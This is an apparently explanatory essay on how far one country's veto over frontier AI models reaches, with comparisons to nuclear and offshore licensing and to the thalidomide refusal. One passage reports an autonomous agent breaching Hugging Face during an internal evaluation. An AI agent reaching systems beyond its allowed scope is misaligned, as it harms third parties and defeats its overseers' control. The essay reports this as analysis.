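# Relocation, regulatory arbitrage and the limits of one country's veto over AI models

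## What a national refusal is and how it can be escaped

Frontier AI models are among the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Since 2023, researchers, legislators and some developers have proposed that a government should examine such models before public release and have the power to block them. In June 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, asked the US government to keep dangerous models out of use much as it grounds unsafe aircraft, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block ‘dangerous’* (2026).

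A national veto is one state's legal power to refuse or withdraw permission for the release or use of a model. A state that can review a model but not block it has a weaker power. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) compares proposals from OpenAI and Anthropic. Only Anthropic's includes a veto, since it would let the government block or reverse a deployment, while OpenAI's proposed evaluator could not block one.

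A veto belongs to one state, but a model can reach users almost anywhere. Regulatory arbitrage means arranging an activity across borders so that the least demanding law applies to it. In *AI regulation*, Lancieri (2025) argues that governments and companies both behave strategically and must weigh the risk of arbitrage against the risk of fragmentation, with different rules in every market. Countries with similar interests may respond by forming clubs with common rules, although Lancieri expects national rivalry to work against such clubs.

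### What a developer submits

In most proposals, the developer must make the case for its own model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Britain introduced the first formal safety cases in 1965 for its nuclear industry, and engineers in such industries keep them up to date from early development until the system is retired.

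*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, and sketches one for an imaginary model with a trillion parameters. The objective is to keep the yearly probability that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. The argument is that the model could not cause such harm even if it tried, because it crosses none of the listed capability red lines. The evidence consists of test results and a report by outside specialists who have attacked the system. The scope covers monitored use over the internet by anyone with a free account, and it allows for a year of improvements in prompting and surrounding software, after which the developer needs a new case.

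Under this method, the reviewer starts by assuming that the system is unsafe, so a regulator can refuse approval because the argument for safety fails, without proving danger. Approval also covers only the stated scope, so approval for monitored access over the internet does not allow a developer to hand out copies of the model.

Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, that critics blame them for false assurance, and that nobody yet knows how to assure the safety of much more capable systems. The last problem makes escape more attractive, because developers gain more by avoiding a demand that is harder to satisfy.

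### What a state refuses, and what follows

A state can require permission for different acts, such as training a model or deploying it. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal modelled on the American certification of aircraft, would require it for both. A firm would first need authorisation for any training run above a set amount of computation. To get it, the firm would submit its security measures and its estimates of the model's capabilities. During training, the regulator and the firm would draw up the requirements for deployment and the experiments to test whether the model meets them. The regulator would issue a document stating the conditions of lawful use only after the model had passed.

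Most licensing regimes for dangerous activities govern deployment, but *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) argues that this may not be enough for AI. Thieves may steal a model, or insiders may leak it, before its release. A developer may also have no plans for a broad release and instead use the model to create intellectual property that it sells in another form.

Two American proposals show how a refusal could work. Under the American AI Security Act, which two members of the House introduced in November 2026, developers would give the National Security Agency access to a model before its first release. The agency would have 30 days to evaluate it, with a possible 30-day extension, and deployment would generally depend on carrying out its recommendations. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the developer could go ahead if the government missed its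 deadline. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would let the government block models it judges unsafe and let the company challenge the decision in federal court, although the negotiators had not yet published the text. A refusal under either proposal would therefore begin a negotiation or a lawsuit.

As of late 2026, China requires providers to pass a security assessment and file with the regulator before releasing AI services to the public. By 31 October, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The United States has no mandatory clearance before public release. Its presidential order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) sets up voluntary government access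 for up to 30 days and expressly does not authorize any mandatory licence. However, in June 2026 the American government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, as *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes. The European Union requires developers of the most powerful models to assess risks, test and report incidents, and has had the power to enforce these requirements since August 2026.

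### Training, weights and access

A developer trains a model by running a very large body of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers, changing those numbers step by step until the network predicts the data well. Further rounds of training shape how the model responds to people. California, New York and Illinois count a model as frontier if its training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, a level that only a handful of models had passed by mid-2026, though analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. Training on this scale needs data centres and a great deal of money, so the state where it happens has facilities to inspect and only a few companies to watch.

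Weights are the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help. They are also easy to move, since a trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard disk. By the time a regulator refuses release, the expensive and visible work of training is over and only a file remains. California's law treats unauthorised access to the weights as a critical safety incident, which the developer must report within 15 days, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

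Hosted access is use of a model over the internet while the weights stay on the provider's servers. The provider can log requests, refuse some of them, close accounts, block users who appear to be in a particular country, and withdraw the model. A government that can give orders to the provider can therefore still act after the model is released.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. The Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model in June 2026, under a licence that lets any company run it on its own hardware. The developer cannot cut off people who run their own copies by switching off servers or closing accounts, and any monitoring built into its own service does not cover those copies. An order to withdraw the model can stop further downloads from the developer's site, but it does not affect copies already downloaded.

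### Home and host countries

How far a refusal reaches depends on which country makes it. The home country is where the developer has its headquarters, staff and main assets. A host country is one where people buy or use the model but the developer is not based.

Suppose a company in California has trained a model. If Brazil refuses it, the company loses its Brazilian customers but can keep using the model and selling it in other countries. A host country like Brazil can only keep the model off its own market and act against any offices, bank accounts or data centres the company has there. The home country, here the United States, can in principle stop the model. Its government can question the staff, search the offices and take control of the servers that hold the weights. It can also forbid training, internal use and publication, and, if its law covers exports, sales abroad.

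A law may apply more widely than it can be enforced. California, New York and Illinois have laws that impose transparency and reporting duties on AI developers, without giving the states a veto. As Mondaq points out, these laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, wherever the developer is. But a state can enforce them against a foreign company only if the company has something within the state's reach.

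### The five ways out

If a state refuses a developer's model, the developer can change the model until the state approves it, or get around the refusal in one of five ways. These differ in what has to cross a border, and so in what a government would have to stop.

| Way out | What the developer does | What crosses the border | Whose refusal it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release in another country | Sells the model where it is lawful and withholds it where it is not | Access for foreign customers, or a copy of the weights in a foreign data centre | A host country's; a home country's only if its law stops at domestic release |
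| Service from abroad | Offers hosted access to users in the refusing state from servers elsewhere | Requests going out and answers coming in; the weights stay abroad | Mainly a host country's |
| Publication of the weights | Puts the file on the internet for anyone to download | The weights themselves, permanently | Either |
| Internal deployment | Uses the model inside the company and releases nothing | The results of the model's work, e.g. software, designs or research | A home country's, if it covers release only |
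| Relocation of the company | Moves headquarters, staff and assets to another state | People, money, legal seat and weights | A home country's |

A company can combine these five routes, such as by moving abroad and then serving its old customers from there. Relocation turns the former home country into a host country, whose government loses control over training and internal use but keeps control over its own market. Publication is the only one of the five that the developer cannot undo.

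If a refusal covers only a model's release, a developer can escape it without going abroad through internal deployment, which means using the model inside the company without releasing it. *Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned internal deployment among the main obstacles to enforcement, since a regulator can see a public launch far more easily than a company's own use. Internal use can also cause harm outside the company. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal evaluation that involved an unreleased model. The breach prompted a bill two days later, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. However, the bill covers only systems that a company offers to third parties and only incidents outside structured testing, according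 to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026), so it would arguably not have covered the breach. California already requires large developers to send the state a summary every three months of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, but this does not give officials the power to forbid that use.

### What a refusal costs the developer

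These ways out matter even if no developer ever takes one, because they affect how seriously developers take the threat of refusal. Let A be what a developer earns from the model with approval, E what it earns by the best way out after a refusal, and S the cost of the safety work that approval requires. A developer that considers only money will do the safety work only if A − S is greater than E. This means S must be less than A − E, which is what a refusal would cost the developer.

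Suppose, for illustration, that approval is worth 100 to a developer, the best way to escape a refusal is worth 70, and the safety work needed for approval costs 40. Complying leaves the developer with 60 and escaping leaves it with 70, so it lets the state refuse. If the state can reduce the value of escaping to 20, the same developer willingly does the safety work, although neither the regulator's standard nor the model has changed. This calculation leaves out reputation, the views of staff and the habit of obeying the law, all of which may keep a company from escaping even when escaping would be more profitable.

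For a host country with a twentieth of the world market, A − E is roughly a twentieth of the developer's revenue, unless other countries follow its decision. For a home country, A − E starts out far larger, but if the company can leave, the country cannot demand more than it would cost the company to move.

Fines can make it more expensive to defy a national refusal. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow fines of up to $2 million a day, and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The bill covers only operators that earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year, or about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum emergency fine would be more than fourteen times the daily revenue of the smallest companies covered. A year of these fines would total $7.3 billion, but a company that earned several times as much from one model could pay that and keep operating, at least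 on paper.

Refusal can also harm the state, and developers know it. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that hundreds of millions of people have come to depend on commercial models, and that sudden loss of access leads foreign governments and businesses to look for other suppliers. Their argument is strongest against withdrawing a model already in use. No business depends on a model that hasn't been released, so a government that refuses before release has less to lose by carrying out its threat.

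## Why a refusal binds a nuclear plant or an offshore installation

Nuclear power and offshore oil are among the industries where governments have longest required a safety case before operation. When a regulator in either industry refuses permission, the company usually has to meet the regulator's demands or give up the project. This is mainly because the plant cannot move, and the law relies on that.

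### Permission for one place

Under Britain's *Nuclear Installations Act 1965*, nobody may use a site to install or operate a nuclear reactor without a licence for that site. In England and Wales, a breach can bring two years in prison. The licence belongs to one company, which cannot transfer it, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) may revoke it at any time. The ONR has broad discretion over whether to grant a licence and on what terms, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing*.

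A nuclear site licence is tied to a particular piece of land. ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026) explains that the applicant supplies a map of the site boundary and the licence covers what lies inside it. If the owner changes, or the company wants to extend the site, ONR has to grant a new licence and revoke the old one. The company needs its licence before it pours the first concrete that matters to nuclear safety, such as the base under the reactor. After that, ONR can set points at which the company must stop work until ONR consents. ONR's guidance for inspectors describes another licence condition, which requires the company to keep control of the whole site and its rights of access.

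The offshore rule ties permission to a stretch of sea. *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* cover the waters around Great Britain, including the parts of the continental shelf that Britain has claimed. An operator must submit a safety case at least six months before running a production installation there, such as an oil platform, and may not start until the authorities accept it. Moving the platform to a new location in these waters requires a fresh acceptance. The authorities can also order changes to a safety case. If the operator's revisions do not satisfy them, they can suspend it, and the platform may not operate during the suspension.

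### Why the operator cannot leave

A nuclear plant stands on the state's own territory, so officials can enter it, seal it or cut its connection to the grid, wherever the owner has its headquarters. The owner cannot escape a refusal by moving the company abroad, because the reactor stays where it is.

The company also cannot make the product without the plant. Closing a reactor or an offshore installation ends its income at once, and a company that may not drill in a particular oil field cannot reach the same oil from another country.

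Most of the danger from a nuclear plant or an offshore installation is close to the site. An explosion on a platform kills the people on board, and a reactor accident does most of its damage in the surrounding region. If a company is refused permission and builds in another country instead, the worst of the risk moves there too, so the refusing state has protected its own population.

Finally, the company cannot recover the money it has spent on the site by selling up or moving. Suppose a plant costs 60 to build and will earn 100 over its lifetime, after running costs. Before construction, the company will accept at most 40 in extra safety costs, since anything more would make the project lose money. After construction, it would accept almost 100 rather than abandon the plant, because the 60 is spent either way. E, the value of the company's best way out, has by then fallen to roughly zero.

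Companies know this and try to learn the regulator's view before they commit the money. ONR offers a voluntary assessment of reactor designs, which a company can complete before it applies for a site licence. ONR rates the commercial risk to the applicant as lowest if the company finishes the full assessment first, and very high if it leaves all review of the design until the licence application. Companies therefore accept early scrutiny that no law requires, to reduce the risk of a late refusal.

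### Rigs that fly foreign flags

Many drilling rigs can move, and they are often registered in countries far from where they work. The Deepwater Horizon was registered in the Marshall Islands. It was drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, off Louisiana, when it exploded in April 2010 and killed 11 people.

A ship's flag state is responsible for the vessel's safety, although other countries can inspect it when it calls at their ports. But under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, only the coastal state may authorise drilling on its continental shelf. The United States has not ratified the convention but applies the same principle in its own law, so BP needed American permits for the well whatever flag the rig flew. American officials approved BP's plans when they could have refused, so the disaster is evidence about the quality of their judgment and does not show that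 the foreign flag let the rig escape their control.

Britain's offshore regulations treat rigs similarly. The owner of an installation that does not produce oil or gas, such as a mobile drilling rig, may not move it in British waters to operate there until the authorities have accepted its safety case. The owner must submit the case at least three months before the move and keep a copy at an address in Great Britain. These duties apply whatever flag the installation flies.

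If Britain refuses a rig, the owner can tow it to another country's waters and hire it out there, so the owner loses much less than the owner of a fixed platform would. The oil company that wants to drill the well is in a weaker position, because it needs a rig that Britain will accept at that location. The state's strongest control is therefore over the oil field, and it would keep that control even if every rig were free to leave.

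The *Nuclear Installations Act 1965* exempts from site licensing any reactor that is part of a means of transport, such as one that drives a ship. ONR advises applicants that deciding which reactors qualify takes technical judgment in each case. Since 2024 the Act has also covered sites in Britain's territorial sea, so putting a reactor in coastal waters does not by itself avoid the need for a licence.

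### A reactor within sight of another capital

Barsebäck, a Swedish nuclear plant with two reactors, began operating in 1975 about 20 km across the water from Copenhagen. Sweden had the power to license it, although many of the people an accident would threaten lived in Denmark. According to *Folketingstidende*, the Danish parliament's official record, one speaker in a debate during the 1981–82 session accepted that studies had found the risk of a major accident to be very low. But the speaker argued that nobody with current knowledge would build a nuclear plant so near the population of Copenhagen and Malmö and the centre of a country's government and economy.

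Denmark could only try to persuade its neighbour. Power Technology, a trade publication, reports that the Danish government had long urged Sweden to close the plant. Sweden decided to do so in 1997, but its parliament had already resolved to phase out nuclear power after a referendum in 1980, so it is hard to tell how much Danish pressure contributed. The reactors closed in 1999 and 2005, by which time Denmark had lived beside a working plant for 30 years.

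Closure was also expensive for Sweden. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Sweden Appendix 1*, published by the industry's trade body, reports that the owner, Sydkraft, challenged the decision's legality, complained to the European Commission and demanded replacement generating capacity instead of money alone. Both reactors closed later than the government's planned dates of 1998 and 2001. Under the settlement, Sydkraft received a 25.8% share in a group that included Ringhals, another Swedish nuclear plant. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the state paid Ringhals' owner, Vattenfall, SEK 2.65 billion (€336 million) for giving up that share.

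Denmark may face the same problem again. DK Havenergi's *Swedish politicians consider possible new nuclear power plant in Barsebäck* (2025) reports that in October 2025 local politicians in Kävlinge, the municipality where Barsebäck stands, were looking into a new nuclear plant there. International rules on cross-border environmental effects would give Denmark the right to be consulted about such a plant, but not to refuse it.

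### How sunk cost presses on the regulator

Money already spent weakens the company, but it can weaken the regulator too. The US Supreme Court divided over this problem in *Power Reactor Co. v. Electricians* (1961). The Atomic Energy Commission, then the American regulator, had allowed a company to start building an experimental reactor near Detroit. The Commission found reasonable assurance that the reactor could operate safely, but it also found that nobody had yet positively established this. Trade unions argued that the Commission should have settled the question before allowing construction.

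The majority let the permit stand, reasoning that the company was building at its own risk and that the law barred the Commission from considering the investment when it later decided whether the reactor could operate. Justice William Douglas, joined by Justice Hugo Black, dissented. He wrote that once a company has invested millions, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant", and that no agency wants to be responsible for a white elephant. The Commission licensed the reactor in 1963, and in 1966 some of its fuel melted, though nobody was hurt. The accident shows that the doubts about safety were reasonable, though it does not prove that money swayed the Commission.

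Far more money was at stake at the Shoreham plant on Long Island, New York. The Long Island Lighting Company announced the plant in the 1960s at an estimated cost of around $70 million and finished building it in 1984 at a final cost of about $6 billion. After the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, federal rules began to require emergency plans for the area around each reactor. Suffolk County, where Shoreham stood, concluded in 1983 that it could not evacuate its residents safely. The county and the state of New York then refused to take part in any evacuation plan.

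The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which by then licensed American reactors, allowed Shoreham to run tests at up to 5% of full power in 1985. In 1987 it changed its rules so that it could approve a company's own emergency plan when local governments would not cooperate. It granted Shoreham a full licence in April 1989, but the company had already agreed with the state to close the plant. Shoreham never ran commercially. A state authority bought it for one dollar, and Long Island's electricity customers paid most of the plant's cost through their bills.

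Douglas's argument fits the federal regulator's behaviour, although the Commission also had a reason unrelated to money, which was to keep local governments from blocking a federal licence. The county and the state had no power to license reactors, but they could stop this one because it needed their roads, police and emergency services, which it could not have found anywhere else. The money already spent on the plant did not save it, but it made the refusal very expensive, and people who had no part in the decision paid for it.

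A regulator can reduce this pressure by deciding earlier. In Britain, a company must justify its reactor's safety in a detailed report before it starts any construction that matters to nuclear safety, while most of its money is still unspent. The Office for Nuclear Regulation can still refuse later, but by then it has dealt with many of the objections that would be most expensive to raise after construction.

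### The design and the plant

A reactor design is information, so one country's refusal does not stop another country from using it. China began building an AP1000, a reactor designed by the American company Westinghouse, at Sanmen on its east coast in 2009, while Britain was still assessing the design. British regulators gave the design only interim approval in 2011, with 51 issues still to resolve, and did not give full approval until 2017. Britain never refused the design, but a refusal would have had no legal effect at Sanmen. Foreign approval does not bind Britain either, since ONR can take account of another regulator's work but a plant in Britain must still meet British requirements.

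A trained AI model is more like a reactor design than a reactor, because a refusal in Britain does not affect copies of the weights in other countries. A model is even easier to move than a design. Anyone who wants to use a reactor design must still find a site, get permission from the government there and spend years and billions on construction. The weights are the finished product, and existing data centres may be able to run them. The destination country may also have no licensing system for AI.

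The data centre that trains the model is more like the plant, because it stands on one state's territory, where officials can cut its power or restrict its supply of chips. However, a reactor must keep running to produce electricity, whereas closing a data centre after training ends does not remove the model. The owner can also train or run another model on the same chips, so a refusal may waste the cost of one training run but leaves most of the building's value intact.

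A state that wants the kind of hold over a developer that ONR has over a reactor company therefore has to act before or during training, as *Certified Safe* proposes with its authorisation for large training runs. If it waits until release, it faces the momentum Douglas described, because the developer has already paid for the training. The developer can also take the finished model elsewhere, which the owners of Shoreham could not do with their plant.

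## Thalidomide and the American refusal of 1960 to 1962

A medicine is much easier to move than a power plant, so a company refused by one country can sell the same tablets in another. The best-known example is thalidomide, which the West German company Chemie Grünenthal put on sale as a sedative in 1957. Doctors also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness, and it caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. *Thalidomide-induced teratogenesis* reports that it was sold in 46 countries. The United States did not approve it at the time, so the case shows what a refusal can achieve when a product is on sale in dozens of other countries.

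### An application that stayed incomplete

In September 1960 the American company Richardson-Merrell, usually called Merrell, applied to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell thalidomide under the name Kevadon. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined the agency a month earlier. In her FDA memoir, *Autobiographical Reflections*, she recalls that her supervisors thought a sleeping pill would be an easy first application.

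The law at the time required a company to show that its drug was safe, but the drug was approved automatically if the FDA raised no objection within 60 days. To prevent that, the agency had to tell the company that its application was incomplete and list what was missing. The chemist working with Kelsey found gaps in the chemistry and mistakes in Merrell's translations from German. The pharmacologist noted that animals tolerated large doses but absorbed the drug poorly, so the animal tests might not show that it was safe. Kelsey found that most of the reports from about 30 doctors were closer to testimonials than to scientific studies.

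Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* describing painful nerve damage in patients who had taken thalidomide for a long time. Merrell's representative, Joseph Murray, had also seen the letter but had not mentioned it in several phone calls. Kelsey reasoned that a drug that could injure an adult's nerves within months might injure a fetus exposed to it for up to nine months. Merrell had studied the drug only in late pregnancy. It offered to add a warning to the label but would not do another study.

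Murray kept asking for a release date. KevinMD's *How one woman prevented a pharmaceutical disaster* (2019) reproduces Kelsey's memo of 26 September 1961, which records that Merrell wanted the drug on the market by Christmas. On 30 November Murray telephoned to say that Grünenthal was withdrawing thalidomide in Germany. Widukind Lenz, a German physician, and William McBride, an Australian one, had separately linked the drug to missing or shortened limbs in newborns. Merrell withdrew its American application on 8 March 1962.

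The FDA never issued a final refusal, but for 14 months it kept finding the application incomplete. In a dissenting account, the Cato Institute (2024) calls Kelsey's heroism a myth, arguing that the delay arose only because she was waiting for more information from Merrell. Kelsey's memoir partly supports this, since she describes her objections as theoretical and says she was not thinking of missing arms or legs. But she had to keep objecting under heavy pressure from a company whose drug was already on sale abroad. The case shows that a regulator can prevent a particular harm without predicting it, as long as the law lets it refuse when evidence of safety is missing.

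### Births at home and abroad

Thalidomide had injured about 10,000 children worldwide by the time Germany and other countries withdrew it in 1961 and 1962, according to *Epidemiological Surveillance of Birth Defects Compatible with Thalidomide Embryopathy in Brazil*. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) gives more than 2,500 cases in Germany and 17 in the United States. Kelsey's memoir attributes ten of the American cases to pills that Merrell supplied for trials and at least seven to pills obtained overseas. She did not claim the list was complete. Doctors kept poor records, some parents did not want publicity, and nobody knows how many miscarriages and stillbirths the drug caused.

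At the West German rate, the United States would have had more than 8,000 cases, since it had about 180 million people and West Germany about 55 million. This rough estimate is probably too high, because West Germans could buy the drug for four years, while an American approval in late 1960 would have come only about a year before the German withdrawal. A quarter of that figure would still be about 2,000 children. To prevent this harm, the FDA only had to withhold approval until the evidence arrived from abroad.

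### Why the refusal protected Americans

Thalidomide harmed only the people who took it and the children they were carrying, so keeping it out of American pharmacies protected Americans from most of the harm, even while it was sold abroad. Anyone who wanted the drug had to bring it in from another country, and few Americans had a reason to do that when their own pharmacies sold other sedatives.

Evidence from foreign use also ended the argument. Helen Taussig, a heart specialist at Johns Hopkins University, investigated in Europe for about six weeks in early 1962, then showed Kelsey photographs and case histories that pointed clearly to the drug. The American refusal had created a comparison group. Taussig reported that US Army hospitals did not use thalidomide and that the children of American servicemen appeared to be unaffected, according to Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide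 Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?*

That comparison also misled H. Weicker, who was studying the German cases. He wrote to American medical centres to ask whether they had seen a similar rise in deformities, and only one, in Merrell's home city of Cincinnati, reported any. Kelsey recalls that Weicker had been led to believe the drug was on sale in the United States, and a letter from the German manufacturer gave the same impression. Weicker concluded that thalidomide could not be the cause, since it would have injured American children too. But the FDA had not approved the drug, so the low American numbers were evidence for the link.

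### Pills that reached Americans anyway

The FDA could block a drug's sale but had little power over its testing. While the application was pending, Merrell gave thalidomide to doctors across the country in what it called a clinical trial. *Suffer the Children*, a book on the disaster quoted in HuffPost's *When Mad Men Met a Sedative*, puts the total at 2,528,412 tablets, 1,267 doctors and some 20,000 patients. At least 207 of the patients were pregnant, according to Medical News Today's *How the thalidomide scandal led to safer drugs*. Merrell told many of the doctors that approval was close and that they need not bother much with records. Many patients did not know the drug was experimental.

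The FDA knew about only the 30 or 40 doctors named in the application. After the German withdrawal, Merrell wrote to 37 doctors, as Scientific American reports, and most of the others heard nothing until early 1962. Kelsey and her colleagues received the full list in late April, and inspectors then had to visit more than 1,000 doctors to collect the remaining pills. The pills were already in the country, so getting around the FDA's refusal did not require moving them across a border.

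Travellers also brought thalidomide into the United States in their luggage. Sherri Chessen, an Arizona television presenter known in the newspapers by her married name, Finkbine, took a British brand that her husband had brought home from England. She became pregnant in May 1962, about five months after the drug had left the British market, and did not learn what the tablets were until July. An Arizona hospital cancelled her planned abortion after the case reached the press, so she had the operation in Sweden. Neither the American refusal nor the British withdrawal removed tablets that people already had at home.

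### No protection for other countries

West Germans were taking a million doses of thalidomide a day in 1960, according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*. Kelsey began to doubt the drug's safety in pregnancy around May 1961, but it stayed on sale in West Germany and Britain for another six months.

Merrell sold Kevadon in Canada for almost a year while the FDA was still asking it for evidence. The company withdrew the drug there only in March 1962, more than three months after Grünenthal's withdrawal and after the Canadian authorities had asked it to. The FDA's stricter review therefore protected people only in the United States.

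Kelsey also blames poor communication for some of the delay in news reaching the FDA from Europe. As far as she could tell, European labels already warned of nerve damage when Merrell applied, but the FDA did not learn of the problem until it had held the application for months.

### The 1962 amendments

Senator Estes Kefauver had spent years trying to pass a drug bill that grew out of his investigation of drug prices. His staff gave the Kelsey story to the *Washington Post*, which put it on the front page on 15 July 1962. Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments unanimously that October.

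The new law required companies to show that a drug was effective as well as safe, and it ended automatic approval when the FDA missed its deadline. The amendments and the regulations that followed in 1963 also closed the gap that Merrell had used. A company now had to send the FDA its safety evidence before testing a drug on people, name its investigators and report serious side effects immediately. Doctors had to obtain patients' consent, a rule that Senator Jacob Javits added at the last minute.

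*The History of Thalidomide* notes that Britain created its Committee on the Safety of Drugs in response to the disaster, and Kelsey writes that other countries adopted rules like the American ones. The veto spread because other governments had seen the harm thalidomide did in countries without one.

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA's power, emphasizes the agency's public reputation. In the Harvard Gazette's *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010), he calls Kelsey's refusal the "most vivid event" in building the belief that the agency keeps Americans safe. That reputation depended on the drug's sale elsewhere. If every country had refused thalidomide, there would have been no injured children to show that Kelsey was right, and Merrell could have gone on calling her unreasonable.

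### The ban on exporting unapproved drugs

Before 1986, American law also prohibited the export of most drugs that the FDA had not approved, apart from supplies for research, according to *U.S. Export of "Pipeline" Drugs*. An FDA refusal therefore kept a drug made in the United States out of foreign markets, but it did not stop an American company from making the same drug abroad.

Manufacturers complained that the ban drove factories out of the country. The record of a hearing by the Senate Committee on Labor and Human Resources, *Drug Price Competition and Patent Term Restoration Act of 1984* (1984), contains evidence on both sides. The committee's chairman, Orrin Hatch, argued that a company could avoid the ban by moving production overseas, so foreign patients received the drug anyway and Americans lost the jobs.

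The hearing record contains one specific example, from Merrell Dow, the successor to the company that had sought approval for thalidomide. Merrell Dow launched the allergy drug terfenadine in Europe in 1981 and applied for American approval in 1983. It estimated that the United States was missing about $22 million of exports in 1984 because the drug could not be exported from there. The company added in its memo that production rarely returns once a foreign plant is running.

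The overall size of the effect is much less certain. American Cyanamid, another manufacturer, estimated that lifting the ban could add about $1.7 billion in yearly exports and, at 30,000 jobs per billion dollars, up to 50,000 jobs. It called the analysis hypothetical and accepted that much foreign production would have continued anyway. The Labor Institute, a New York research group, estimated 2,482 jobs. It assumed about 11,400 jobs per billion dollars because drug factories are highly automated. It also left out drugs that companies already made abroad, citing Merrell Dow's remark that such production does not come back, and expected about 40% of the new manufacturing to go to Puerto Rico for its tax breaks.

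These estimates partly measure different things. The Labor Institute calculated how many jobs the country would gain by lifting the ban, and that number could be small even if the ban had already driven many factories away. Neither estimate shows how many factories left because of the ban, since taxes and foreign rules requiring local production also drew companies abroad. The record therefore supports the complaint that the ban moved some production, but does not show that the ban moved most of it.

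Supporters of the ban on exporting unapproved drugs feared that companies would sell dangerous drugs in countries with weak regulators. Critics replied that the ban was paternalistic and that other countries had the right to judge a drug for themselves, according to *Regulating the Export of Unapproved Drugs*. After nearly a decade of debate, Congress allowed some exports in 1986, on conditions that included actively seeking American approval and exporting only to listed countries. Congress replaced those conditions in 1996. The FDA's *Export Requirements for Unapproved Drugs* describes the present rule, which lets a company export an unapproved drug to any country whose laws allow the drug, provided that Canada, Japan, an EU member or another listed jurisdiction has authorised it.

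### How far the comparison with AI holds

The thalidomide case is a good comparison on the burden of proof, because Kelsey, like a regulator reviewing a safety case, could refuse approval without proving danger. Under the American AI Security Act, a developer would be free to go ahead if the regulator missed its deadline, much as drugs were approved automatically when the FDA missed its own, until Congress abolished that rule in 1962.

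Merrell's distribution of thalidomide samples resembles the use of an AI model before release, either inside the company or by selected customers. A law that covered only public release would miss such use. Congress addressed the problem for drugs by extending control to testing, and an AI law could likewise extend control to internal deployment.

The thalidomide comparison is weaker for leaked models. A patient can take a tablet only once, and FDA inspectors could collect the remaining supply from doctors' offices. Model weights can be copied and reused, so a single leak could reach as many people as millions of tablets. AI can also harm people who have never used it, for example when someone abroad uses a model to attack American computers.

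Americans learned that thalidomide was dangerous because thousands of children in other countries were born with injuries, and the FDA had no part in deciding to expose them. A country that refuses an AI model while others accept it could benefit in the same way, by watching for accidents abroad before it decides. This is unfair to the people who bear the risk, and it may not protect the country that waits. Thalidomide had been on sale for four years before doctors identified it as the cause, even though the injuries were of a rare type and easy to see. Harm from AI may be harder to trace to a model, or a single attack may reach the refusing country before it can learn from the others.

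## Which harms a national refusal can keep out

The United States' refusal to approve thalidomide kept most of the drug's harm out of the country, but AI models can cause harm in more ways than a drug can. How much harm a country can prevent by refusing a model depends on where the harm starts and where its effects are felt.

Some harm falls on users or the people around them, as when a chatbot gives bad medical advice or a pupil uses an image generator to make a fake sexual picture of a classmate. Other harm crosses borders, as when someone uses a model to attack computers in another country or to get help with a biological weapon whose effects spread. A model can also do harm while its developer is still testing it, before it has outside users.

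| Harm | Where it lands | What a host country's refusal prevents | What a home country's refusal prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| To users and the people around them | Mostly in the user's own country | Most of it, but only in that country | Most of it everywhere, if the law covers sales abroad |
| Across borders | Anywhere | Attacks by people in that country who cannot get around the refusal | Attacks using that model from any country, until another developer releases a similar one |
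| From a model in testing | Any computer the model can reach | Nothing | Nothing if the law covers only release; much of it if the law covers training and internal use |

### Harm to users and the people around them

In the Australian state of Victoria, a child protection worker reportedly used ChatGPT to draft a Children's Court report that contained mistakes and played down the risk to the child (AI Incident Database, *ChatGPT Reportedly Introduces Errors in Critical Child Protection Court Report*). The state's information commissioner then ordered the child protection agency to stop using generative AI services (MediaNama, *Australian Information Commissioner Halts GenAI Use for Child Protection Agency*, 2024). The order covered one agency, and OpenAI went on selling ChatGPT elsewhere, but a local order could still deal with this harm because the worker and the child were both in Victoria.

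A national refusal works the same way on a larger scale, protecting the country's residents whatever other governments decide. A host country can also get part of this protection by setting conditions. OpenAI's *The Australian Online Safety Act* describes the filters, blocklists and other tools the company uses to stop people from generating or finding illegal content, and includes guidance for Australians who think the company is breaking the Act.

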